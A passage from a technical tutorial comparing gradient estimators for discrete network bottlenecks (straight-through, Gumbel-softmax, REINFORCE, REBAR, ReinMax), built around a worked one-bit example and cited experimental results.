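After this substitution, the terms with Iⱼ cancel, again because the slopes of the probabilities sum to 0. This leaves the average straight-through estimate, Σⱼ πⱼ f′(Iⱼ) · dπ/dθ. The straight line is the only approximation, so the estimator goes wrong where the loss curves between the options. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes the estimator as an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation to the gradient.

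In the one-bit problem, the true difference f(1) − f(0) is 0.1. Extrapolating from b = 0 gives −0.9, which is 1 too low, and extrapolating from b = 1 gives 1.1, which is 1 too high. The errors cancel on average only when 0 and 1 are equally likely, which is why the table shows the correct gradient at p = 0.5.

The theorem covers only the variant that draws an option at random and uses the softmax slope in the backward pass. Some people make that softmax softer or sharper by changing its temperature, hoping to reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues argue that this cannot reduce the bias the way it does for Gumbel-softmax, which smooths the draw itself. In their tests, the straight-through estimator worked better at temperatures of 1 or more, which smooth the estimate.

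A forward pass that always takes the most likely option can behave worse. *AAC* (2026), a work on route search, gives an example with two options worth 2 and −1 and an objective equal to the absolute value. Mixing the options in proportions p and 1 − p gives |3p − 1|, whose slope at p = 0.4 is +3. The hard choice there is the second option, so the estimator differentiates the absolute value at −1 and returns −3. It returns −3 for every p below one half and +3 for every p above it. These slopes cancel out over the whole range, but the objective is 1 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1, so training is not following the gradient of any continuous function that joins the two true values.

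### A derivation for binary networks

Shekhovtsov and Yanush derive the estimator in a different way, which shows when it is reliable. They consider units that output xᵢ = sign(aᵢ − zᵢ), where zᵢ is random noise. Each unit outputs +1 with probability F(aᵢ), where F(a) is the probability that the noise is below a. This makes the average loss smooth.

To get its gradient, they compare the loss for the drawn outputs x with the loss after flipping one unit, and weight the difference by how quickly that unit's probability changes. This is unbiased, but it requires an extra run of the later layers for every unit. They then replace the difference with a straight-line estimate,

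L(x) − L(x with unit i flipped) ≈ 2xᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ,

which needs only one backward pass. The result is Hinton's procedure, with 2F′(aᵢ) as the slope.

This derivation explains the different slopes. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives the clipped identity, logistic noise gives the tanh slope, and triangular noise gives the triangular one. The slope should therefore match the noise in the forward pass. When the two matched, the choice of noise made little difference. Three networks trained to recognize small colour images (CIFAR-10) scored 89.6% with logistic noise, 89.7% with uniform noise and 89.5% with triangular noise.

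The estimator is unbiased if the loss is linear in each unit while the others stay fixed, so the loss may contain products of different units but not squares. The estimate therefore depends on how the loss is written. Since b² = b for a bit, the loss (b − 0.45)² equals 0.1b + 0.2025 at both possible values. The straight-through estimator gives the exact gradient, 0.1 · p(1 − p), when applied to the second formula. The loss can always be rewritten this way, but Shekhovtsov and Yanush note that this is practical only for simple cases such as a quadratic loss. Nobody can do this for the many layers that usually follow a bottleneck.

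For other losses, they show that the average estimate is sure to point in a useful direction if the average slope for each unit is larger than the most that slope can change per unit of movement in xᵢ. This condition is strict. In the one-bit problem, rewritten with values −1 and +1, it guarantees the right sign only for p above 0.95, although the sign is right for every p above 0.45.

The condition is easier to meet when each unit has less influence. If the layer after the bottleneck mixes n bits with random weights of the usual size, the possible change in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Shekhovtsov and Yanush checked this with autoencoders that compress news posts to 8, 64 or 256 bits. The biased estimators consistently produced wrong directions when there were few bits, and all of them became more accurate as bits were added. Skipping the random draw or using the identity slope added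 more bias. A bottleneck kept very small so that people can read it may therefore be the hardest kind to train this way.

Each binary layer in a stack adds another straight-line approximation. For binary *weights*, however, the same paper derives the identity slope as a sound optimization method, so its criticism applies only to activations.

### Exact coupling, approximate inference

*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) separates the exact part of the estimator from the approximate part. A gradient compares the average loss at one parameter setting with the average loss at a slightly different one. If the two averages are estimated from independent random draws, the noise is much larger than the difference between them. A coupling links the draws without changing the probability distribution of either.

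Suppose the probability that a bit is 1 rises from p to p + ε. The calculation draws a bit b at the original probability, then keeps or flips it, with weights chosen so that the resulting bit is 1 with total weight p + ε. One of the weights may be negative, but this is harmless in the calculation. These steps are exact. The approximation is to pass the weighted mean of the two possible bits, b + ε, through the rest of the network instead of the bits themselves. Differentiating the result with respect to ε gives the straight-through estimator.

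In the one-bit problem, let p rise from 0.20 to 0.21 and let the first draw be b = 0. The second draw then has a 0.01 chance of being 1, which changes the average loss by 0.01 × 0.1 = +0.001. Passing the second draw's mean, 0.01, through the loss instead gives a change of (0.01 − 0.45)² − 0.45² = −0.0089. The sign is wrong because the calculation evaluates the loss at 0.01, a value no bit can take. The same coupling gives an unbiased estimator if one runs the network on the flipped bit instead of the mean, so the coupling can stay and only the use of the mean has to be replaced.

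### Why it often works

One reason is that the straight-through estimator needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (Yang and Aamodt, 2025) compares it with methods that perturb the parameters and measure the change in loss. These methods are unbiased for a slightly smoothed loss, but they need two runs of the network per perturbation, and their estimates are very noisy when there are few perturbations. Training takes many small steps, so a direction that is usually roughly right can be more useful than an accurate one that takes far longer to compute. *MuProp* (2015) attributes the estimator's success to its similarity to backpropagation, though an unbiased method did significantly better on some of the paper's tasks.

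The forward pass also stays exact, so the later layers learn from the same discrete symbols they will receive in use. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies on this exact forward pass in simulations where one of several reactions occurs at each step. The simulated events remain discrete, and the biased gradients were good enough to fit the parameters in every application it reports.

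The estimator's bias sometimes helps. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, study networks whose weights, not activations, are rounded to a few values. Suppose the loss is flat while a weight is between −0.6 and 0.6 and rises steeply outside that range, and the weight is 0.55. Ordinary training doesn't move the weight, because the slope there is zero, but rounding moves it to 1, where the loss is high. The straight-through estimator applies the slope at 1 to the unrounded weight, which drops below 0.5 and then rounds to 0. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of recovery occurs under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, and their experiments on vision and language models are consistent with this. The argument applies only loosely to codes, because a network recomputes its codes for every input.

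Few general guarantees exist for the straight-through estimator. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network with binary activations, a particular loss and parameters that start at zero. It shows that in this setting the identity version of the estimator is exactly stochastic subgradient descent on a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global one. No comparable result exists for deep networks with a bottleneck in the middle, so the people who build them have to monitor training.

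### Signs that it is failing

A common symptom is a value that keeps crossing a threshold. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) gives a simple example, a weight w whose rounded value should be 0.7. Between 0.5 and 1.5, w rounds to 1, and the estimated gradient pushes it down with a size of 0.3. Just below 0.5, it rounds to 0, and the gradient pushes it up with a size of 0.7. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, w goes from 0.52 to 0.49, then to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. It never settles, because the estimated gradient is zero only when the rounded value is 0.7, and rounding can't produce that value. The paper also shows that one oscillating parameter can make the gradient of another much noisier.

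A threshold bit in the one-bit problem would behave the same way, with a push of 1.1 on one side and −0.9 on the other. *Q-MINO* (Li, 2026) links such oscillations to the mismatch between the estimated gradient and the rounded network, and finds them especially at very low precision. For a discrete bottleneck, one can save the network at intervals and count how often each input's code changes. Some changes are normal early on, but if they continue while the loss stays level, the estimator is a likely cause. According to Yang and Aamodt, the flaws tend to appear late in training.

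The probabilities of random bits can also stay well away from 0 and 1. In the one-bit problem, p hovers around 0.45, although fixing the bit at one value would lower the loss. Intermediate probabilities do not prove that training has failed, because the loss may include a term that rewards randomness, or two codes may work equally well. A useful check is to fix each such bit at 0, then at 1, and compare the losses.

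A flat loss curve does not show whether the network or the estimator is limiting progress. Shekhovtsov and Yanush tested this by switching to an unbiased estimator after 1,000 epochs. With 8 and 64 bits, the straight-through runs had seemed stuck, and in some cases their loss had been rising, but it fell quickly after the switch. They conclude that the biased training had brought the parameters close to a good solution and that the accumulated error was easy to correct. A practical approach is therefore to train with the straight-through estimator and finish with an unbiased one.

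Researchers can measure the bias directly if the bottleneck is small. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose bottleneck has four variables with eight possible values each, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 states. They ran every state to compute the exact gradient, then measured the angle between it and each estimate. Researchers can run the same check on a scaled-down copy of a larger bottleneck, but because the bias depends on the number of bits, the estimator may look worse in the copy than it is at full size.

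## Gumbel-softmax: replacing a hard choice with a smooth one during training

Gumbel-softmax makes the choice smooth during training by having the network pass on a blend of options, which might include 53% of one and 43% of another. Backpropagation can compute gradients through this blend. After training, the network makes a hard choice instead. The gradients are correct on average for the smoothed network, so the error comes from the difference between that network and the discrete one used after training. A setting called the temperature controls this difference.

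### Drawing an option by adding noise

Gumbel-softmax builds on the Gumbel-max trick, an older way of drawing one option at random from options with probabilities π₁, …, πₙ. For each option, the trick draws a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ), called Gumbel noise. It then chooses the option with the largest ln πᵢ + gᵢ. Option i is chosen with probability exactly πᵢ.

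The proof treats the draw as a race. The quantity Eᵢ = −ln Uᵢ follows the exponential distribution, the standard model of the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Since gᵢ = −ln Eᵢ,

ln πᵢ + gᵢ = −ln(Eᵢ/πᵢ),

so the largest score belongs to the option with the shortest time Eᵢ/πᵢ. Dividing by πᵢ gives a waiting time with rate πᵢ, and the chance that option i is still waiting at time t is e^(−πᵢt). Option i wins if its event happens at some time t while all the others are still waiting. Adding up over all t gives

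P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ πᵢ e^(−πᵢt) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ e^(−πⱼt) dt = πᵢ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt = πᵢ,

because the probabilities in the exponent sum to 1.

For example, three options might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and noise values of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives scores of −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31, −1.20 + 1.1 = −0.10 and −2.30 − 0.3 = −2.60, so the second option has the highest score and is chosen this time.

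The network's parameters affect only the ln πᵢ terms, and the noise comes from a fixed distribution. Once we have drawn the noise, we can treat it as a constant, so the scores depend smoothly on the parameters. Only the final step, taking the maximum, blocks the gradient.

### From the maximum to a softmax

Two teams independently published the same remedy in November 2016: Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*. Both replace the maximum with a softmax at temperature τ:

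yᵢ = e^((ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

With the same noise as before, the temperature decides how close the blend comes to a hard choice.

| Temperature τ | Smooth sample |
|---|---|
| 10 | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.53, 0.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.11, 0.89, 0.00) |
| approaching 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

The softmax keeps the scores in order, so the largest entry of y is always the option that the Gumbel-max trick would have chosen. Rounding a smooth sample therefore gives option i with probability πᵢ at every temperature, and the discrete network can use the trained parameters unchanged. The average of the smooth samples, however, shifts towards equal shares as τ rises. With two options at τ = 1, an option with a probability of 0.1 gets an average share of 0.18.

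For a single bit, only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and that difference follows the logistic distribution. The smooth bit is

x = sigmoid((θ + ℓ)/τ), with ℓ = ln U − ln(1 − U),

where sigmoid(θ) = p is the probability that the hard bit is 1.

### The one-bit problem at different temperatures

The one-bit problem, where the loss is (b − 0.45)² and the best answer is to always choose 0, comes from *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017). They used it to show that Gumbel-softmax can settle on a random answer even when the best answer isn't random. We can calculate where it settles.

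Training on smooth bits minimizes the average of (x − 0.45)². At τ = 1, the slope of this average with respect to θ is the average of 2(x − 0.45) · x(1 − x). When p = 0.5 (θ = 0), x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the slope is 2(1/12 − 0.45/6) = 1/60. At that point, the slope increases at a rate of 1/30 per unit of θ. If that rate stayed constant, the slope would reach zero at θ = −0.5, where p ≈ 0.38.

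Exact formulas confirm this estimate. With α = p/(1 − p), the averages of x and x² at τ = 1 are

E[x] = α(α − 1 − ln α)/(1 − α)² and E[x²] = α(1 − α² + 2α ln α)/(1 − α)³,

and the smooth loss is E[x²] − 0.9 E[x] + 0.2025. Its minimum is at p = 0.377.

| p | Average loss with hard bits | Average loss with smooth bits, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.086 |
| 0.377 | 0.240 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.116 |
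| 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

The smooth loss is lowest at an intermediate p because blends of 0 and 1 can land near 0.45, while a bit must be either 0 or 1. Someone who watched only the training loss would expect 0.082, but the discrete network's loss is 0.240.

Tucker and colleagues point out that lowering the temperature solves this particular problem. For small p and τ below 1, the smooth loss is 0.2025 plus a positive multiple of p × (0.1 − τ). If τ is above 0.1, increasing p from 0 lowers the loss, and training ends at a random answer. If τ is below 0.1, increasing p raises the loss, so p = 0 is correctly the best answer.

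But lower temperatures make the gradient noisier. The table gives the average and the spread (standard deviation) of single estimates at p = 0.5, where the exact gradient of the discrete problem is 0.025. The last column gives the number of draws we must average to reduce the spread to the size of the gradient itself.

| Temperature τ | Average estimate | Spread | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
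| 1 | 0.017 | 0.07 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.29 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.94 | 1,400 |

At a low temperature τ, the smooth bit is almost exactly 0 or 1 on most draws, and its slope is then close to zero. The slope is large only when the noise leaves the two options nearly tied. These near-ties occur with probability proportional to τ, and the slope is then proportional to 1/τ. As τ approaches 0, the average slope stays the same but comes from rarer and larger values, so the variance grows without limit.

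*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in simulations of many interacting people or firms. Low temperatures gave noisy gradients. At τ = 1 the gradient estimates varied little, but they moved further from the true gradient as the simulated steps accumulated. A network with several sampled bottlenecks in a row might have a similar problem.

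### Keeping the forward pass hard

Jang and colleagues also described a straight-through version. It draws the noise and passes on the hard winner D, but uses the slope of the smooth sample y in the backward pass. Written with the stop-gradient function, the network passes on y + sg(D − y). In the three-option example, later layers would receive (0, 1, 0), while the backward pass would differentiate the softmax at (0.43, 0.53, 0.04). Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, note that a single setting in the software library PyTorch turns this version on.

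The plain straight-through estimator differentiates the probabilities π, which are the same whichever option wins. In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the backward pass reuses the noise that decided the winner, so the slope depends on that particular draw.

Like plain straight-through, straight-through Gumbel-softmax trains the later layers on hard symbols, but it loses a guarantee that the fully smooth version has. The smooth version gives unbiased gradients of the smooth loss, so we at least know what training minimizes. *The Concrete Distribution* contrasts this with straight-through methods, which nobody had shown to follow the gradient of any loss, and *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) repeats the point.

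In the one-bit problem at τ = 1, the straight-through version settles at p ≈ 0.43. That is slightly better than the plain estimator's 0.45 and worse than the fully smooth version's 0.377, but all three values are wrong.

The fully smooth version also did better in the experiments of Jang and colleagues, even though they evaluated the models with hard choices. A mismatch between training and use is therefore not always the larger problem. They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and measured an upper limit on how badly the model predicts an image, where lower is better. With 20 variables of ten options each, the smooth version scored 101.5 and the straight-through version 107.8. With 200 bits, the scores were 105.0 and 111.5. In predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the smooth version was better by less than one point.

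### Does the bias vanish as the temperature falls?

For the fully smooth version it does. For the straight-through version, Wang and Bui (2026) say in *Beyond ReinMax* that a lower temperature τ usually gives low bias but high variance. A refinement called Gumbel-Rao reduces the variance by averaging over the noise that could have produced the same choice. Zhu and colleagues argue that some bias remains however low the temperature is.

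Their result concerns a single choice among codes, each tied to a vector. It assumes that the loss is smooth, with limits on how strongly it curves and how quickly its slope changes. Under these assumptions, the distance between the average estimate and the true gradient is at most

C × E‖e_hard − e_soft‖ + O(τ) + O(‖Σ‖).

Here e_hard is the vector of the winning code, e_soft is the blend used in the backward pass, Σ measures how widely the code vectors scatter under the network's probabilities, and C is a constant. They add that if the most likely code has a probability below 1 and the loss has a clear slope at that code, the bias remains as τ approaches 0 because the hard and soft vectors stay apart.

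The claim is too general, and a single bit is enough to show why. At very low temperatures, only near-ties contribute to the gradient, and in a near-tie the hard bit is 0 or 1 equally often. For a loss f, the average straight-through estimate therefore approaches

p(1 − p) × [f′(0) + f′(1)]/2,

while the exact gradient is p(1 − p) × [f(1) − f(0)]. The one-bit problem meets all the assumptions, and its two slopes are −0.9 and 1.1. Their mean is 0.1, which is exactly f(1) − f(0), so the bias disappears. The same happens for every quadratic loss.

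For other losses, the bias remains. If f(b) = b³, the slopes at 0 and 1 are 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, but the true difference is 1, so the estimate stays 50% too large at any low temperature. The loss b − sin(2πb) from the previous section has slopes of the wrong sign at both 0 and 1, and its estimate has the wrong sign at every temperature.

The stated reason also needs correcting. For almost any draw of the noise, the soft vector does approach the hard one as τ falls. The bias remains because the "constant" C includes the steepest slope of the soft vector, which grows like 1/τ and cancels the shrinking gap. The fully smooth version avoids this bias because it evaluates the slope of the loss at the blend itself. Near-ties can produce blends anywhere between 0 and 1, so these slopes average out to f(1) − f(0), whatever the shape of f.

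The lemma supports an alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose for fast image generators, which is to pass on the probability-weighted average of the code vectors without adding noise. The error is small when nearly all the probability is on one code, which is true of their generators but usually not of an ordinary bottleneck early in training. In the one-bit problem, this method would pass on p and settle at 0.45.

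### What a smooth value can carry

The gap between 0.082 and 0.240 in the one-bit problem arose with a fixed target. In a real network, the layers on both sides of the bottleneck can adapt to the smooth values, which can widen the gap considerably. A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits, but Maddison and colleagues warn that a smooth version can carry far more, because precise values between the extremes can also encode information.

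At τ = 10, a single smooth bit can carry three messages. Scores θ of −10, 0 and 10 give values near 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the noise moves them by only about 0.04, so later layers can easily distinguish them. The network would then have learned to use three symbols on a channel that has two, because rounding turns the lowest value into 0, the highest into 1, and the middle one into 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is much harder at τ = 1, where a score of 0 gives values spread evenly from 0 to 1, which no later layer can distinguish as a separate message.

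Maddison and colleagues tested this using a network with layers of binary units that predicted half a digit. They trained it at a range of temperatures and measured its loss with smooth and with rounded units. At higher temperatures the units tended to take values between the extremes, and the rounded network did noticeably worse than the smooth one.

They also showed that with n options, the distribution of smooth samples has no peak in the interior if τ is at most 1/(n − 1), whatever the probabilities are. This limit is 1 for a bit and 0.14 for eight options, but about 0.0001 for a codebook of 10,000, which would make the gradients too noisy to use. In practice the limit is stricter than necessary, since samples become more sharply peaked as n grows. The best temperatures in their experiments were 1 for four options and 2/3 for eight, and they recommend starting near 2/3. The choice of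 noise also matters. If normally distributed noise goes through a sigmoid, the density falls to zero at both ends at every temperature, so the smooth bit always stays away from 0 and 1 to some degree.

The risk is greater for someone who wants to read the codes than for someone who only wants a low loss, because the rounded codes may look orderly even if the network relies on the fractions that rounding removes. Researchers can check for this throughout training by running the same held-out data through the network with smooth values and then with hard ones, and comparing the losses. If the difference grows, the network is using information that the hard codes cannot hold.

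### Annealing

Starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, known as annealing, aims to get steady gradients early and nearly discrete codes late. For their autoencoders, Jang and colleagues used

τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)),

where t counts training steps and r was 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 7,000 or 69,000 steps. The floor keeps the variance under control, so even at the end the samples are not fully hard. Annealing isn't always necessary. Jang and colleagues kept τ at 1 for the task of predicting half a digit, and Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures throughout.

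In other networks, whether training works at all depends on the temperature schedule. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, trained a network to infer a rule from examples, such as "shift this list three places to the left". The network's inductor writes a short program using a list of 512 codes. Its interpreter executes the program one code at a time and, after each step, expresses the intermediate result as a choice among output symbols. Both use Gumbel-softmax, with the temperature falling from 8 to 0.5 in the inductor and from 2 to 0.5 in the interpreter.

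They varied how long this decline lasted within a 100,000-step training run and measured accuracy, averaged over three runs, on shifts like those seen in training.

| Steps taken to lower the temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 100% |
| 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 | 100% |

A slow schedule did no harm here, but a fast one ruined the result. A likely explanation is that the temperature fell too early, leaving most gradients close to zero and the rest very noisy before the codes had acquired any useful meaning. This is one small task, so the 10,000-step threshold won't carry over to other networks, but the result suggests erring on the slow side.

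In a second experiment, the full network reached 97% accuracy on rules unlike those in training, such as longer shifts or combinations of operations that had appeared only separately in training. Accuracy fell to 76% without Gumbel sampling in the inductor and to 5% without it in the interpreter. Macfarlane and colleagues suggest that the inductor can still learn to put most of its probability on one code without noise. Removing the program's discreteness altogether brought accuracy close to zero, so in the inductor the list of codes mattered more than the noise.

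They do not explain why the interpreter depends so much more on sampling. It may depend more because its intermediate result feeds into the next step. A blend can then carry extra information from step to step, and the network may come to rely on patterns that hold only for programs of familiar length. Noise makes such blends unreliable, which pushes the network towards clear choices.

This network also keeps its smooth values after training. Given a new rule, it improves its first guess at the program by following gradients, which requires a smooth program. This search raised its accuracy on the longer shifts from 0% to 99%. Macfarlane and colleagues execute the smooth program directly, because a final hard draw could differ from what the search had optimized. That avoids the gap between training and use, but makes the bottleneck only approximately discrete. The most likely codes at each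 position closely summarize the program that ran, but a reader would have to execute the rounded version to find out whether it gives the same answers.

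## Choosing between estimators by their bias and noise

The straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, even though a code can't change by a small amount. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, doesn't need that gradient. It is unbiased, but its individual estimates vary so much that the plain version rarely trains a large network. Most later estimators are designed to reduce either the noise of REINFORCE or the bias of the straight-through estimator.

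### REINFORCE and its baseline

REINFORCE draws a code, runs the network and multiplies the loss by the rate at which the log-probability of that code changes with the parameters:

estimate = L(code) × ∂ ln P(code)/∂θ.

Since P × ∂ ln P/∂θ = ∂P/∂θ, the average over all draws is the sum of L(code) × ∂P(code)/∂θ, which is the true gradient.

For one bit with p = sigmoid(θ), the second factor in the REINFORCE estimate is b − p. In the one-bit problem, the loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0, so at p = 0.5 REINFORCE returns either 0.3025 × 0.5 = 0.151 or 0.2025 × (−0.5) = −0.101. The average is the exact gradient, 0.025, but the standard deviation is 0.126, five times as large.

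Nearly all this scatter comes from the overall size of the loss, which does not indicate which value is better. We can remove the scatter by subtracting a baseline of 0.2525 from the loss. The two estimates become 0.05 × 0.5 and (−0.05) × (−0.5), both equal to 0.025. A fixed baseline does not change the average estimate, because b − p averages to zero.

REINFORCE gets noisier as the bottleneck grows. Suppose 128 such bits contribute to one loss, which is then about 32. Without a baseline, the estimate for each bit is roughly +16 or −16. The best constant baseline cuts the scatter to 0.28, which is still 11 times the signal, because the other 127 bits also affect the loss used in each bit's estimate. The straight-through estimator has a scatter of 0.25 in this problem however many bits there are, because backpropagation computes a separate slope for each bit. It is therefore noisier than REINFORCE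 for one bit and becomes less noisy only when enough bits are added.

### Control variates and REBAR

A baseline is a simple case of a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the estimate. If h is the estimate and g the control variate, the corrected estimate is

h − ηg + ηE[g],

where E[g] is the average of g. The correction leaves the average of h unchanged for any fixed η. With the best η, which is Cov(h, g)/Var(g), a share 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, where ρ is the correlation between h and g. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves 75% of the variance, and one of 0.9 leaves 19%, so a useful control variate has to follow the estimate closely.

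REBAR gets its control variate from Gumbel-softmax, because the loss for a relaxed bit close to 0 or 1 should resemble the loss for the discrete bit. For a single bit and a loss f, the method works as follows.

1. Add logistic noise to θ to get a score z. Set b to 1 if z is above zero and to 0 otherwise, and compute the smooth bit x = sigmoid(z/τ).
2. Draw another score z̃ from those that would have given the same b, and compute x̃ = sigmoid(z̃/τ).
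3. Apply REINFORCE to the difference between the hard and smooth losses, [f(b) − ηf(x̃)] × (b − p).
4. Add η times the slope of f(x) with respect to θ, and subtract η times the slope of f(x̃).

The score z̃ is ln(1 + r/(1 − p)) if the hard bit b is 1 and −ln(1 + r/p) if b is 0, where r = v/(1 − v) and v is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For p = v = 0.5 and τ = 1, x̃ is 0.75 if b is 1 and 0.25 if b is 0.

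The result is unbiased because two ways of calculating the gradient of the average smooth loss give the same answer on average. The first is to backpropagate through x directly. The second is to draw b first and then x̃, so that θ affects both how often each b occurs and where x̃ then falls. The terms that steps 3 and 4 add to plain REINFORCE therefore average to zero. This holds at every temperature, so Tucker and colleagues can adjust τ and η during training purely to reduce the noise.

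Tucker and colleagues tested REBAR on models of handwritten digits with 200 random binary units. In the version with nonlinear layers, the training loss was 101.1 with REBAR, 102.2 with NVIL (REINFORCE with a learned baseline) and 102.8 with Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1. The order was reversed on unseen digits, where the loss was 99.5 for Gumbel-softmax, 100.0 for NVIL and 100.7 for REBAR. They attributed this to overfitting, so the better gradient estimate lowered the training loss but gave a slightly worse model. REBAR also takes about twice the computation per step, and a stack of n random layers needs n passes.

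RELAX extends the idea by learning the control variate. It replaces the smooth loss with a separate function trained to reduce the noise, so it also works when the loss is not differentiable.

### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

The straight-through estimator extrapolates in a straight line from the option drawn to every other option. Liu and colleagues, who proved this, also proposed a correction called ReinMax, which averages the slopes at the two ends:

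f(Iᵢ) − f(Iⱼ) ≈ ½[f′(Iᵢ) + f′(Iⱼ)] · (Iᵢ − Iⱼ).

Wang and Bui point out that this is the trapezoidal rule for the area under a curve. The rule is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate, so ReinMax is unbiased for any quadratic loss.

One run of the network supplies the slope at only one option. But over many draws every option gets its turn, so ReinMax can weight the slopes to make the average come out right. For a single bit, the straight-through estimator multiplies f′(b) by p(1 − p). ReinMax multiplies it by

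½[p(1 − p) + (b − p)²].

At p = 0.2, where the straight-through estimator has the wrong sign in the one-bit problem, the estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 0 | Average | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.242 | −0.041 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.2825 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Straight-through | 0.176 | −0.144 | −0.080 | 0.128 |
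| ReinMax | 0.440 | −0.090 | 0.016 | 0.212 |

ReinMax gives the exact gradient of 0.016 on average, but is noisier, mainly because it gives a large weight to the rare draw. It can still fail when the loss isn't quadratic. For one bit, its average matches that of straight-through Gumbel-softmax at a very low temperature, so it makes the same errors on the losses b³ and b − sin(2πb).

With more than two options, ReinMax takes the softmax slope at the point halfway between the probabilities and the option drawn, doubles the resulting estimate, and subtracts half the ordinary straight-through estimate. This adds almost no computation. In an autoencoder with 30 variables of ten options each, Liu and colleagues measured 5.2 seconds per epoch for both ReinMax and straight-through.

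They also trained autoencoders with 200 bits and compared the losses with published results for unbiased estimators under the same conditions. On handwritten digits, the loss was 97.8 for ReinMax, 102.0 for RELAX and 100.5 for RODEO, a more recent relative of REINFORCE. On a harder set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the losses were 107.5, 115.7 and 115.0, in the same order. The gain was less certain when networks had to learn to parse nested list operations. ReinMax got 68.1% of test cases right and the straight-through estimator 66.3%, but straight-through Gumbel-softmax got 67.3% with a spread of 2.5 points between runs.

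### Reducing the noise again

Wang and Bui measured the noise in ReinMax's gradient estimates. They trained an autoencoder with four variables of eight options each for 50 epochs, then drew 1,024 estimates with the parameters and images fixed. The standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the straight-through estimator, so ReinMax needs about seven times as many draws for an equally steady average. To find the cause, they replaced the drawn option in ReinMax's halfway point with the most likely option. The standard deviation fell to 2.87, but the change made the estimator too biased to use.

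Their remedies build on Gumbel-Rao, a less noisy form of straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Gumbel-Rao draws the winning option first, then averages the softmax gradient over many sets of noise that give the same winner. This leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged, and the later layers still run only once. In the one-bit problem at p = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, averaging over all such noise reduces the scatter from about 0.65 to 0.25.

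ReinMax-Rao (March 2026) replaces the noisy part of ReinMax with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV, from the same paper, keeps that part and uses a control variate. It subtracts a multiple of the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate and adds back the same multiple of the Gumbel-Rao estimate, which stands in for the average of the estimate it subtracted. In theory this shouldn't change the bias, but in practice ReinMax-CV was more biased than ReinMax. Wang and Bui attribute this to a shortcut in the usual Gumbel-Rao code.

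They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits for 160 epochs with each estimator. The table gives the loss on unseen digits, where lower is better.

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 options | 24 variables, 4 options | 8 variables, 64 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.0 | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.7 | 103.8 | 106.0 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.6 | 102.9 | 113.7 |
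| ReinMax | 127.3 | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 103.3 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 102.5 | 103.0 |

Switching from the straight-through estimator to ReinMax improved the loss by 10 to 12 points. The newer refinements changed it by about one point at most and did not always improve it. ReinMax-Rao, the least noisy of the three, did best when each variable had 64 options, which suggests that noise matters more when there are many options.

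The extra averaging also takes time. Wang and Bui found Gumbel-Rao and their own two methods about three times slower than the rest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gumbel-Rao with 1,000 sets of noise hardly slowed the 30-variable autoencoder, but it raised peak memory from 13 to 600 megabytes. On a simple quadratic problem with 128 bits, it took 6.6 seconds per epoch instead of 0.2.

### Separate temperatures and gradual choices

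*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the straight-through estimator two temperatures. The forward temperature sets how random the choice is, and the backward temperature sets how evenly the gradient spreads over the options. If the backward temperature is low, currently unlikely options receive almost no gradient and may never be used.

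| Task | Best forward temperature | Best backward temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying clothing images with 400 binary units | 0.1 | 0.7 |
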